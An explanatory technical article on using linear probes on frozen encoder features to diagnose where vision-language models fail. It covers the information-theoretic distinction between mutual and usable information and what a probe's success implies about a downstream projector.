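# Probing frozen representations to test whether a category is present before a downstream layer

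## What a probe on frozen features is meant to settle

Probing shows what information a neural network holds at a chosen point. A researcher runs examples through the network, records the numbers it computes at that point, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a label from those numbers alone. If the probe does well on new examples, the numbers contain information about the label in some form. Developers often use probing to find out which part of a system to fix when it makes a mistake.

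Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce text, are a typical case. In most of them, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into the form that a language model takes as input, and the language model writes the answer. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tested one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. When they asked it what was in each photo, it named 5.9% of the flowers correctly. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. When the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained a single linear layer on its outputs, that layer reached 98.6% accuracy.

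Either the encoder failed to separate the kinds of flower, or it separated them and the later parts failed to turn the difference into a name. The linear layer's 98.6% is strong evidence that the later parts failed. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the linear layer had learned from labelled flowers and only had to pick one of 102 answers, while LLaVA had to produce the name itself. But the format of the question explains only some of the gap. LLaVA scored between 3.5% and 6.6% with other prompt wordings, 10.2% when the prompt listed the names in random order, and 26.8% with the best method of scoring each candidate name by its probability.

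Newer models show a smaller gap of the same kind. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) gave 15 models five-way multiple-choice questions built from four image datasets. Molmo averaged 68.4%, against 86.7% for its CLIP encoder, and the best model they tested was still 4.6 points behind its encoder. They trained no probe in this comparison. They tested each encoder by selecting the caption whose vector lay closest to the image's vector. This shows that some information was lost between the encoder and the answer, but not how much more the encoder's vectors contained.

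Researchers use different names for the two diagnoses. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates "perceptual" failures, where the encoder never represented the information, from "extraction" failures, where the language model did not parse it. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls much the same pair "blindness" and "decoding failure". It uses a probe that checks each of 361 image patches for a black stone on a board.

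### The parts of the test

A *representation* is what a network computes for an input at a given layer, such as the vectors that the encoder outputs. Everything before that layer is *upstream* and everything after it is *downstream*. In LLaVA, the encoder is upstream and the projector (some papers call it a connector) is the first downstream component. The *category* is the label whose presence is in question, here the kind of flower. The upstream part is *frozen* if none of its weights change while the probe trains. A *linear probe* computes only a weighted sum of the representation's components. Its *held-out accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on examples not used to train it.

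For a yes-or-no category the usual linear probe is logistic regression:

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the representation of one image, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $y$ is 1 if the image belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The vector $w$ holds one weight for each component of $h$, and $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum $w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d$. The bias $b$ shifts the threshold this sum must exceed for the probe to predict the category. The rest of the formula converts $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability between 0 and 1. With made-up values $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82, so the probe predicts the category. It does so whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero, so it can only divide the space of representations with one flat boundary.

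Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. With more than two categories, $w$ becomes a matrix $W$ with one row per category, $b$ becomes a vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

These probes are much smaller than the models they examine, but they can still memorise their training data. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of models that fail to use what is in the image, applies regularised logistic regression to image features, including a 1,024-component vector from a CLIP encoder. A yes-or-no probe on that vector has 1,025 parameters, and a probe for 102 kinds of flower would have 104,550. With a few hundred training images, either could score well on the training set by chance, so only the score on held-out images counts. Researchers often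 rotate which examples they hold out (cross-validation).

### Why the upstream part has to stay frozen

Suppose CLIP had discarded the differences between flower species. If a researcher trained the encoder and the classifier together on labelled photographs, the classifier's errors would also update the encoder's weights until its vectors differed by species. Accuracy would then be high, but it would not show whether those differences were present in the original encoder's vectors, which are the ones the failing model's projector received.

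The probe has to use features from the encoder that the failing model runs. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* bases its main result on features from each of six models' own encoders. It also probes a separate CLIP encoder that none of the six uses, and treats that probe's accuracy as a fact about the set of images. A high score on the CLIP probe means that the images differ in ways some encoder can pick up, but it doesn't show that any of the six models' encoders picks up those differences.

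The practice of leaving the model unchanged while training a probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who gave the linear probe its name in this setting in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the model. They wrote that inserting probes amounts to asking whether there is "any information about factor \_\_\_" in that part of the model. They liked linear probes partly because fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a bad solution when a better one exists. They also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

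Freezing the encoder also saves computation, because it needs to process each image only once and the probe can then train on stored vectors. With a pretrained image classifier, Alain and Bengio processed about 100 examples a second when they ran the full model and about 6,000 when they read saved features from disk.

Their paper already uses probes to diagnose a faulty network. They built a network of 128 layers, deliberately too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned, and its falling error gave no sign of a problem. Probes showed that the skipped half carried no useful signal. However, this conclusion infers a missing signal from poor probe scores, which has turned out to be harder to defend than inferring that a signal is present from good ones.

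### Four outcomes

Put the probe's result next to the full model's and there are four combinations, each with a reading that suggests itself at once.

| Probe on the encoder | Full model | Tempting reading | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The category is there and the later parts use it. | The model may get its answer from some other cue. |
| Succeeds | Fails | The encoder kept the category; the fault is downstream. | The probe may have learned a cue that only accompanies the category. |
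| Fails | Succeeds | The later parts can read something that the probe can't. | The two tests may differ in difficulty. |
| Fails | Fails | The encoder lost the category, and no projector could get it back. | The probe may be too simple or have too few examples. |

Flowers102 belongs in the second row. So does a video task from *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which the model had to identify which of four directions a simple shape was moving in. A probe on the frozen encoder was right 99.8% of the time and the model 27.6%, with chance at 25%. Lee and colleagues then trained the projector and small add-on weights in the language model while keeping the encoder frozen, and the model's score rose to 99.7%. This moved the case to the first row, which is strong confirmation that the fault was downstream.

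A probe on the encoder can't show whether a downstream failure comes from the projector, the language model or the wording of the question. Lee and colleagues also caution that a successful probe does not imply that the model can directly use the signal when it generates text.

The third row looks odd at first, since the full model gets the image only through the encoder. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*. Qwen2.5-VL answered 94.84% of multiple-choice questions about aircraft types correctly, while a linear probe on its visual features scored 62.07%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features are not discriminative enough for fine-grained classification. That conclusion seems too quick, because the probe had to choose among all the classes, a harder task than choosing from the short list of options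 in each multiple-choice question. The information that let the model pick the right aircraft so often also presumably came through those same features.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025), an example of the fourth row, attributes weak spatial understanding in several models to encoders that capture the arrangement of objects poorly. This interpretation is natural and may well be correct, but it needs more support than the one in the second row.

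A successful probe shows that the category can be recovered from the frozen vectors, because its weights do so on new images. Someone who doubts this has to argue that the probe picked up the wrong thing or that examples leaked between training and test. Both problems occur, but both can be checked. A failed probe rules out only that this kind of probe, trained on this many examples of these vectors, finds the category. That result alone isn't enough to show that the encoder lost the category, because that claim covers every way of reading the representation, including any the projector might learn.

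### How researchers came to read the scores

For years, many researchers inferred absence from a low probe score as readily as they inferred presence from a high one. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how language researchers interpreted their probes. They took high scores as evidence that a representation was of high quality, or that its information was readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. They took low scores to mean that the property was missing or unusable. Belinkov quotes one paper's claim that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". He also cites a more cautious claim, that the property may only be absent in a *useful* form, given how people are likely to use the representation. This qualification matters because "present" can mean either that the information exists at all or that a particular reader can extract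 it, which later literature calls usable information.

Belinkov's main complaint was that a probe can successfully decode a property from a representation even if the model doesn't use that property. This is a serious problem for explaining how a model arrives at its correct answers, which is the first row of the table. It matters less in the second row, where the model has visibly failed to produce the category and nobody claims that it used the information well.

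Current guidance is stricter about what a probe's failure can show. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the linear probe much as Alain and Bengio did, and say that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. They consider it appropriate to use a probe to establish that a property is encoded, but inappropriate to conclude from low accuracy that it is not. They also want researchers to report a baseline with random labels, keep probes as simple as the question allows, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They are surely right about a low score on its own, but it is less obvious that their rule should still hold once someone has shown that the probe would have detected the signal.

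### Other jobs for the same tool

Much of the probing literature has different aims, so its standards don't always apply here. One such aim is to rank pretrained encoders. Yu and colleagues also use linear probes for this, and find that encoders trained by contrast (pulling matching images and texts together, pushing mismatched ones apart) separate fine-grained categories better than encoders trained to generate or reconstruct. A ranking needs only relative scores, and a probe too weak to find everything may be about equally weak for every encoder. Belinkov notes a few studies in which stronger probes raised the scores without changing the trends. Relative scores are not enough for finding a fault, which requires an absolute claim about one encoder.

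Probes are also used to monitor models that are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that run on a deployed language model's internal vectors and sort incoming text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a second language model do it. Engineers judge such a probe by how many cases it gets right on real traffic. If it misses too many, they can try a bigger probe or another layer without deciding whether the information was absent. A monitor can also rely on a cue that merely accompanies its target, as long as the two keep appearing together. In a diagnostic probe, the same shortcut could lead engineers to conclude that the encoder had kept a category it had in fact lost, and to work on the projector instead.

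## What it means for a category to be present

The two senses of "present" have different measures. *Mutual information* measures all the information a representation contains about the category, however hard it is to extract. *Usable information* measures only what a specified class of models can extract. If a linear probe can predict the category from the representation, the category is *linearly decodable*. A representation can contain complete information about a category even when a linear probe can extract none of it, so researchers who agree on every measurement of an encoder can still disagree about whether it kept the category.

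### Mutual information

Let $Y$ be the category of an image drawn at random, and $R$ its representation. The entropy of $Y$ is the uncertainty about the category before anyone looks at the representation, in bits:

$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of images in category $y$. A yes-or-no category has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally common, and about 0.47 bits if 90% of the answers are yes. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Mutual information is the difference:

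$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

If every vector determines the category, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals $H(Y)$. If the vectors leave the odds unchanged, the mutual information is zero. Most cases fall in between. For example, if a yes-or-no category is balanced and each vector shifts the odds from 50:50 to 90:10 in one direction or the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

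The definition doesn't limit how much computation it may take to recover the category from the vector. It assumes an ideal reader who knows the exact probability of every category given every vector.

Under the *data processing inequality*, no computation on $R$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. For any function $t$:

$$I(t(R);Y) \le I(R;Y)$$

Each layer of a frozen network is such a function. If a layer maps two vectors to the same output, no later layer can separate them. If it never does that, someone with enough computing power could undo the layer, and the mutual information stays the same. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, applies the inequality to several layers at once. Together they carry as much information as the earliest of them, because its output determines the others.

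Alain and Bengio accepted that layers never add information, but found that linear probes did better on deeper layers. They compared a picture with a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information, but the picture is more useful to someone who wants to know whether it shows a lion.

### Usable information

Encrypted text is a clearer example of the same point. Suppose an analyst wants to sort messages by topic, but they are encrypted with RSA, a public-key scheme. With the public key and unlimited computing power, the analyst could recover the plain text, so the encrypted messages have the same mutual information with the topic as the plain ones. But a text classifier that could learn to sort the plain messages would do little better than guess if it were trained on the encrypted ones.

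Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the reader. They begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the reader is able to compute, which they call a predictive family (a *reader family* in the terms used here). Each function $f$ in the set takes a vector $r$ and returns a probability for every category, and $f[r](y)$ is the probability it gives to category $y$. The family's remaining uncertainty about the category is

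$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right]$$

and the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

The penalty $-\log_2 f[R](Y)$ is zero when $f$ gives the true category a probability of 1, is 1 bit when that probability is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over images, and $\inf$ takes the lowest average that any function in the family can reach or approach. The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity when the functions are not given the vector. Usable information is therefore the number of bits by which access to the vector reduces the family's lowest average penalty.

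Xu and colleagues require the family to include readers that ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family of ordinary classifiers, it is at most equal to mutual information. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) also derives this bound for neural networks. The notation has an arrow because the measure has a direction. Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so $A$ can be highly usable for predicting $B$ even when $B$ is almost useless for predicting $A$.

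The entropy of the labels minus the probe's average penalty on held-out examples gives an estimate of usable information. A balanced yes-or-no category has an entropy of 1 bit, so an average penalty of 0.3 bits gives an estimate of 0.7 bits. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) use this estimate to test datasets for language models. They set a tolerance of 0.01 bits because an estimate can land slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. They also point out that training doesn't necessarily find the best function in the family. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error from having finitely many examples. This limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for more complex families.

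Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, unlike mutual information. A reader $f$ from $\mathcal{V}$ placed after a layer $t$ computes $f(t(r))$. This whole computation is also a function of $r$, but $\mathcal{V}$ may not contain it. For example, a family of text classifiers doesn't include functions that decrypt the text and then classify it, but its classifiers can be applied after a layer that does the decryption. If $\mathcal{V}$ already contains every combination of the layer with one of its own readers, the layer can't increase usable information. A linear layer therefore can't increase it for linear probes, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

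Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, observed such a rise in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. They trained linear probes to tell which of 76 words a clip of speech contained. The probes' estimates of mutual information were highest in the middle layers, although the true value can't increase from one layer to the next. They then treated the rest of the network as part of the probe and trained it together with the final linear layer, which gave higher estimates than the linear probe alone. They concluded that the word information was already present before the middle layers, and that the linear probe had missed some of it because it was in a non-linear form.

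### A category that logistic regression can't find

In the smallest example of a non-linear form, the representation is equally likely to be $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, and the category is "yes" if the product of its two components is positive. Programmers call this pattern XOR, or "exclusive or".

| $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Product $r_1r_2$ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
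| −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | no |

Each point determines its category, so the mutual information between point and category is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no category. But the two "yes" points average to $(0,0)$, as do the two "no" points, and neither component alone helps predict the category.

Logistic regression on these points learns weights of zero and gives every point a probability of one half. Any weight that raised the score of $(1,1)$ would lower the score of $(-1,-1)$, which has the same label, by the same amount, and this would increase the loss on the second point more than it reduced the loss on the first. The linear probe therefore performs at chance. If its input is the product $r_1r_2$ instead, it can classify every example correctly. Computing the product raises the usable information for linear probes from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual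 information stays at 1 bit.

A network can compute whether the signs of $r_1$ and $r_2$ match without a special multiplication unit. The quantity $|r_1 + r_2|$ is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. Two ordinary units can compute it together, each outputting its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Even two linear classifiers in sequence can recover a category that no linear probe can predict. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show this with clusters of points in the four quadrants of a plane. The first classifier computes a weighted sum for each quadrant and outputs the quadrant with the largest sum. Choosing the largest sum is the non-linear step. The second classifier receives only that quadrant's label and assigns it to one of two categories using a weighted sum over the four labels. Ravfogel and colleagues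 also proved that, under certain assumptions, a first classifier with only two possible outputs can't pass the category on in this way. They were correcting earlier work that assumed a linear output layer could never recover a category once linear probes could no longer predict it.

### The theorem about class means

In the XOR case the two class means coincide and logistic regression learns nothing. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that these two facts always go together. Their paper presents a method for removing a category from a representation, and it rests on the following equivalence. The mean vector is the same in every category,

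$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid Y = k] = \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{for every category } k,$$

if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss one chooses. A constant predictor gives the same answer for every image. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses, and the penalty that trains logistic regression has this property. The theorem also assumes that every category occurs and that the vectors have finite means.

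One direction of the proof follows almost directly from convexity. Replacing every vector with the mean of its category can't increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the means are equal, the replacement gives every image the same vector, so the predictor's output is constant and its loss is at least that of the best constant. Its loss before the replacement must therefore have been at least that high too. For the other direction, if the means differ, a small weight along their difference lowers the loss of logistic regression below that of the best constant.

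The theorem applies to the whole population of images, and the means in a sample are almost never exactly equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that equal means in the data used to fit an eraser don't guarantee equal means in new data. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much better than a constant prediction a linear probe will do when the means differ slightly.

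*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the result to polynomial predictors. A degree-2 predictor can use squares and products of pairs of components, a degree-3 predictor can also use products of three, and so on. For the usual classification loss, a predictor of degree at most $N$ can beat a constant one unless the averages of all such products up to degree $N$ are the same in every category. In the XOR case, the average of $r_1r_2$ is 1 in one category and −1 in the other, so a degree-2 predictor succeeds where a linear one fails.

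Quirke and Belrose also edited the images in a standard training set until every class had the same means and covariances. Two modern image networks still learned to classify the edited images. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on the original images. Because the editing treated each class differently, it had added class information in a form that only more expressive models could use. A deep network can therefore detect a category very well even when the classes have equal means and covariances.

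### Ninety per cent accuracy from a useless predictor

It is tempting to shorten the theorem to "equal means, so no linear classifier works". That is false, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Take a representation with a single component:

- In class A it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1.
- In class B it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1.

Both means are zero, since $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$ and class B is the mirror image of class A. If the classes are equally common, logistic regression gives every example a probability of one half. But a linear classifier with a weight of 1 and a threshold at zero, which predicts A for negative values and B for positive ones, is right 90% of the time.

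Logistic regression does not learn the rule because its loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With a weight of 1, the loss is about 0.45 bits for each common value and about 13 bits for each rare value, which gets a confident wrong answer. The average is 1.7 bits, worse than the 1 bit from predicting 50:50 every time. Smaller weights lower the average, but it only falls to 1 bit when the weight reaches zero.

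He and colleagues note a related gap for AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. They observe that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the classes have equal means. In the example, ranking by the component itself puts a random B above a random A 81% of the time.

The mutual information is again 1 bit, because no value occurs in both classes. By the polynomial theorem, a predictor of degree 2 can't separate the classes, since the average square is 9 in both. A predictor of degree 3 can, because the average cube is 72 in class A and −72 in class B. For example, $r^3 - 10r$ is positive for both values of A and negative for both values of B. Clipping every value to the range from −1 to 1 would also work, because it would move the class means to −0.8 and 0.8, and logistic regression would then find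 the threshold. But clipping is non-linear, so it gives the probe a larger reader family.

The rare values in this example were chosen to cancel the common ones exactly, but differences can also cancel in real image vectors. He and colleagues used the LEACE method on chest X-rays to equalise the means of images with and without a chest tube. Classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Tubes were much more common in patients diagnosed with a collapsed lung, so the overall means could agree while the means within each diagnosis differed. The researchers found such leftover differences in all four general-purpose image encoders they tested on photographs of faces. A reader that is also given the diagnosis belongs to a different family from one given only the vector.

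### The dispute over the right notion

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that a probe should estimate mutual information. Their reasoning starts from a bound. If a probe's expected penalty is $L$, then

$$I(R;Y) \ge H(Y) - L$$

The gap between the mutual information and a probe's estimate of it measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Because every probe underestimates the mutual information and the best probe underestimates it least, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the highest-scoring probe they can find, however complex. Others had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes, and had designed control tasks to check for that. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, for mutual information, there is no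 difference between learning the task and revealing what the representation encodes.

But Pimentel and colleagues also give the best argument against using mutual information. BERT, a language model, turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. If it never gives two different sentences the same vectors, then the vectors determine the sentence, and by the data processing inequality they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. This follows without training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that a perfect probe would provide insight into language but none into the representation.

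The argument also applies to images. If an encoder never gives two different photographs the same vectors, it has kept everything that the pixels reveal about a flower's species. In this sense almost no encoder loses a category. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which can give different inputs the same vectors. Still, an encoder that fails to separate species presumably gives their photographs vectors that differ, but in ways too small or too tangled for any practical probe or downstream layer to use.

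For each estimate of how much information word vectors contain about part of speech, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks as probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They compared BERT's vectors with fastText's, which are the same for a word in every sentence. If BERT's vectors determine which word they represent, they should contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's. However, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower in Turkish, and it was higher than fastText's in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible results to limited training data and call for a formal account of how easy information is to extract. Even with the best probes, their estimates measured what those networks could learn from the training examples rather than all the information in the vectors.

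In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the theorem about BERT and conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They imagine a representation that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. This representation would have as much mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's vectors do, but BERT's vectors would be far more useful. They prefer usable information, and they treat the choice of reader family as a hypothesis about how the property is encoded.

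They also measured how much a representation adds to information the probe already has. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. When they also gave the linear probe the model's input word vectors, the information that the layers added to those vectors lasted much deeper into the network. Only the information already available from the input vectors had faded.

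Choi and colleagues take a middle position. They keep mutual information as the quantity of interest but treat a linear probe as a possibly poor estimate of it, so a low score may underestimate a large quantity. Hewitt and colleagues don't disagree with them about any experiment here, but they interpret the same score, if the probe is well trained, as an accurate measurement of a small quantity.

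Usable information is the better choice for finding a fault. The engineer wants to know whether some later layer could have produced the category, and such a layer has a fixed size and design. An answer that assumes unlimited computing power doesn't help the engineer decide which part to retrain. Failed probes also couldn't show that the representation has no mutual information with the category. Belrose and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a representation could encode a category cryptographically, so that no feasible computation could extract it.

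To choose the family of probes, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same architecture as the component whose access to the information is in question. This was a change from the 2020 paper. They built a probe with the architecture of an attention head, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT's vectors. They estimated the total information about that structure at 31.2 bits per sentence. The attention-head probe extracted up to 28.0 bits, while a more constrained probe of a kind used in earlier work extracted only 23. The vectors of an untrained network gave no comparable result. BERT's own attention heads, with their weights unchanged, produced nothing that strongly resembled the grammatical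 structure.

The same vectors yielded 23 bits for one reader family and 28 for another, so the amount of grammar that can be read from BERT depends on the family. A claim that a category is present is incomplete unless it names the reader family, and naming it matters even more for a claim of absence. If one family can read the category, so can any larger family that includes it, but if that family fails, only the smaller families within it are certain to fail too. For example, if logistic regression can read a flower's species from an encoder's vectors, so can every family that includes logistic regression. If it can't, a family with one more non-linear step still might, as in the XOR case. How much a probe's success implies about a projector therefore depends on whether the projector's family includes the probe's.

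## From a successful probe to what the projector could extract

A projector that receives the same vectors as a successful linear probe should be able to extract the category too. Written out, the argument is:

1. On held-out examples, a probe predicts the category from the frozen representation.
2. The projector receives the same representation.
3. The projector and a readout after it can together compute whatever the probe computes.
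4. Therefore, with some setting of the projector's weights, a readout after it predicts the category as well as the probe does.

The *readout* is a classifier that takes the projector's output. In a vision-language model, the readout is the language model, but one linear layer is enough for the argument. The conclusion is only that a suitable setting exists. The projector in the failing model may have a different setting, and training may never find the suitable one.

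### Matching the probe's input to the projector's

The held-out score applies only to examples like those in the test set, and so does the conclusion about the projector. If the probe classifies 90% of studio photographs correctly, some projector setting supports 90% accuracy on them, but perhaps much less on holiday snapshots. The argument works even if the probe relies on a cue that merely accompanies the category, because the projector could extract the same cue, although neither would then be detecting the category itself.

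An encoder produces many vectors, usually one per image patch at every layer and often a summary vector for the whole image. If the probe and the projector use different vectors, the probe's success doesn't guarantee that the projector could extract the category. When the probe takes the summary vector from a later layer than the projector's patch vectors, the layers in between may have made the category easier to read. When the probe is on an earlier layer, the layers in between may have discarded the category before it reached the projector. If the projector receives everything the probe does and more, the extra components aren't a problem because it can give them zero weight.

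Probes inside the language model are even further from the projector's input. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. At the position where the model produces its answer, a probe predicted the correct answer 94.1% of the time. The model was right 58.5% of the time, and 59.6% when the researchers replaced the image with a grey blank. They conclude that the probe had detected a default in the language model rather than anything in the image. Probes on the averaged vectors from the image positions were only 59% to 67% accurate across the three spatial directions they studied. The 94.1% result is therefore not evidence that the projector's input contained the vertical arrangement.

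### The linear case

A linear projector multiplies the representation $h$, which has $d$ components, by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $d$ columns. The result has $m$ components. A linear readout with weights $u$ then computes

$$u \cdot (Wh) = (W^\top u) \cdot h$$

where $W^\top$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the original components, with weights $W^\top u$. Every linear readout after the projector is therefore also a linear readout before it, with the same bias. If $L(w,b)$ is the expected loss of a probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ on $h$, then

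$$\inf_{w,b} L(w,b) \;\le\; \inf_{u,b} L(W^\top u, b)$$

because the search on the left includes every candidate on the right. Over the whole population of images, no linear readout after $W$ beats the best one before it. The same is true of accuracy, if one picks the most accurate readout in each place. Logistic regression picks the readout with the lowest loss instead, so its accuracy can rise slightly after the projector even with unlimited data.

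The argument from probe to projector also depends on the reverse claim, that some projector preserves any given probe. For a yes-or-no category, the first row of $W$ can be the probe's weights $w$, and the readout can give weight 1 to the first output component and 0 to the others, so it computes exactly what the probe computed. A probe for $K$ categories compares $K$ weighted sums, and only the differences between them matter, so $K-1$ rows are enough. Flowers102 has 102 kinds of flower, so it needs at most 101 rows.

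Once training has fixed $W$, the projector preserves a probe if and only if the probe's weights are a linear combination of the rows of $W$. Every probe meets this condition if $W$ has rank $d$, which requires at least as many rows as columns. A linear projector from 1,024-component CLIP vectors to Llama-2-7B's 4,096-component vectors has more rows than columns, and almost any choice of weights gives it full rank. A full-rank projector keeps a linearly decodable category linearly decodable, but it can shrink the category's direction so much that a practical readout has trouble finding it.

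### Why the score can still rise after a linear projector

When training images are few, a probe after the projector can score higher than one before it, partly because a projector that drops noisy directions leaves the probe fewer ways to overfit.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) give an idea of how large this effect can be. They trained linear regression probes to predict people's years of birth from 4,096-component vectors in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. They scaled the years so that guessing the average has a squared error of about 1. Without a penalty on large weights, the probe's error was 0.05 on the 80% of prompts used for training and 0.38 on the rest. With a strong penalty, the error rose to 0.27 on the training prompts but fell to 0.28 on the rest.

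The projector can also change how the penalty acts. For one principal direction of the data (one of a set of uncorrelated axes along which the vectors vary), Emneby and colleagues give the probe's weight as

$$w_v = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $c$ is the covariance between the coordinate on that axis and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the coordinate's variance, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Now suppose a projector multiplies this coordinate by $s$ without mixing it with others. The covariance becomes $sc$ and the variance $s^2\sigma^2$. Expressed as a weight on the original coordinate, the probe's new weight is

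$$\frac{s^2c}{s^2\sigma^2 + \lambda/n} = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/(ns^2)}$$

Amplifying the direction by $s$ therefore divides its penalty by $s^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\lambda/n = 1$, the penalty cuts the weight to 20% of its unpenalised value. If the projector amplifies the direction fourfold, the penalty cuts the weight only to 80% of its unpenalised value. The category is then easier to detect with the probe, although the projector has added no information. The formula covers regression on numerical targets, but a penalty on the weights of logistic regression should have a similar effect.

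### Non-linear projectors

Many projectors have two layers with a non-linear step between them. Given enough units, such a network can do everything a linear projector can. If its units output zero in place of any negative sum, two of them can reproduce any weighted sum $x$:

$$x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

If a linear probe can read a category from the frozen representation, a two-layer projector could extract it too. But the projector can also compute XOR, which a linear probe can't, so a linear readout after the projector can succeed where a linear probe before it fails. With a linear projector, the readout can do no better than the probe given unlimited data. That limit doesn't hold for a two-layer projector.

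A linear probe's accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on what a non-linear projector could extract. If the probe scores 99%, some setting of the projector's weights can reach at least 99%, provided the projector is wide enough, but a probe score of 50% doesn't limit how well the projector could do.

Researchers can get a tighter estimate by giving the probe the projector's own architecture, following the principle from Pimentel and colleagues' 2022 paper. They train a fresh copy of the projector, together with a linear readout, to predict the category from the frozen vectors. If this succeeds, the copy's weights are a setting of the projector that extracts the category, so nobody has to argue for the third premise. Failure is harder to interpret than with logistic regression, because training a two-layer network is not a convex problem and may stop at a poor solution. The copy also has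 many more weights to fit to the same labelled images.

### Designs that break the third premise

Some common design choices let a probe compute things that the projector can't:

- The projector may average the patch vectors before processing them. A probe that received the patches separately can use *where* in the image a feature appeared, and the averaged vector no longer contains this.
- The output may be too narrow. A linear projector with 20 output components can't reproduce every probe that compares 102 weighted sums. Even for a yes-or-no category, the one component it needs has to compete with everything else the language model needs to know about the image.
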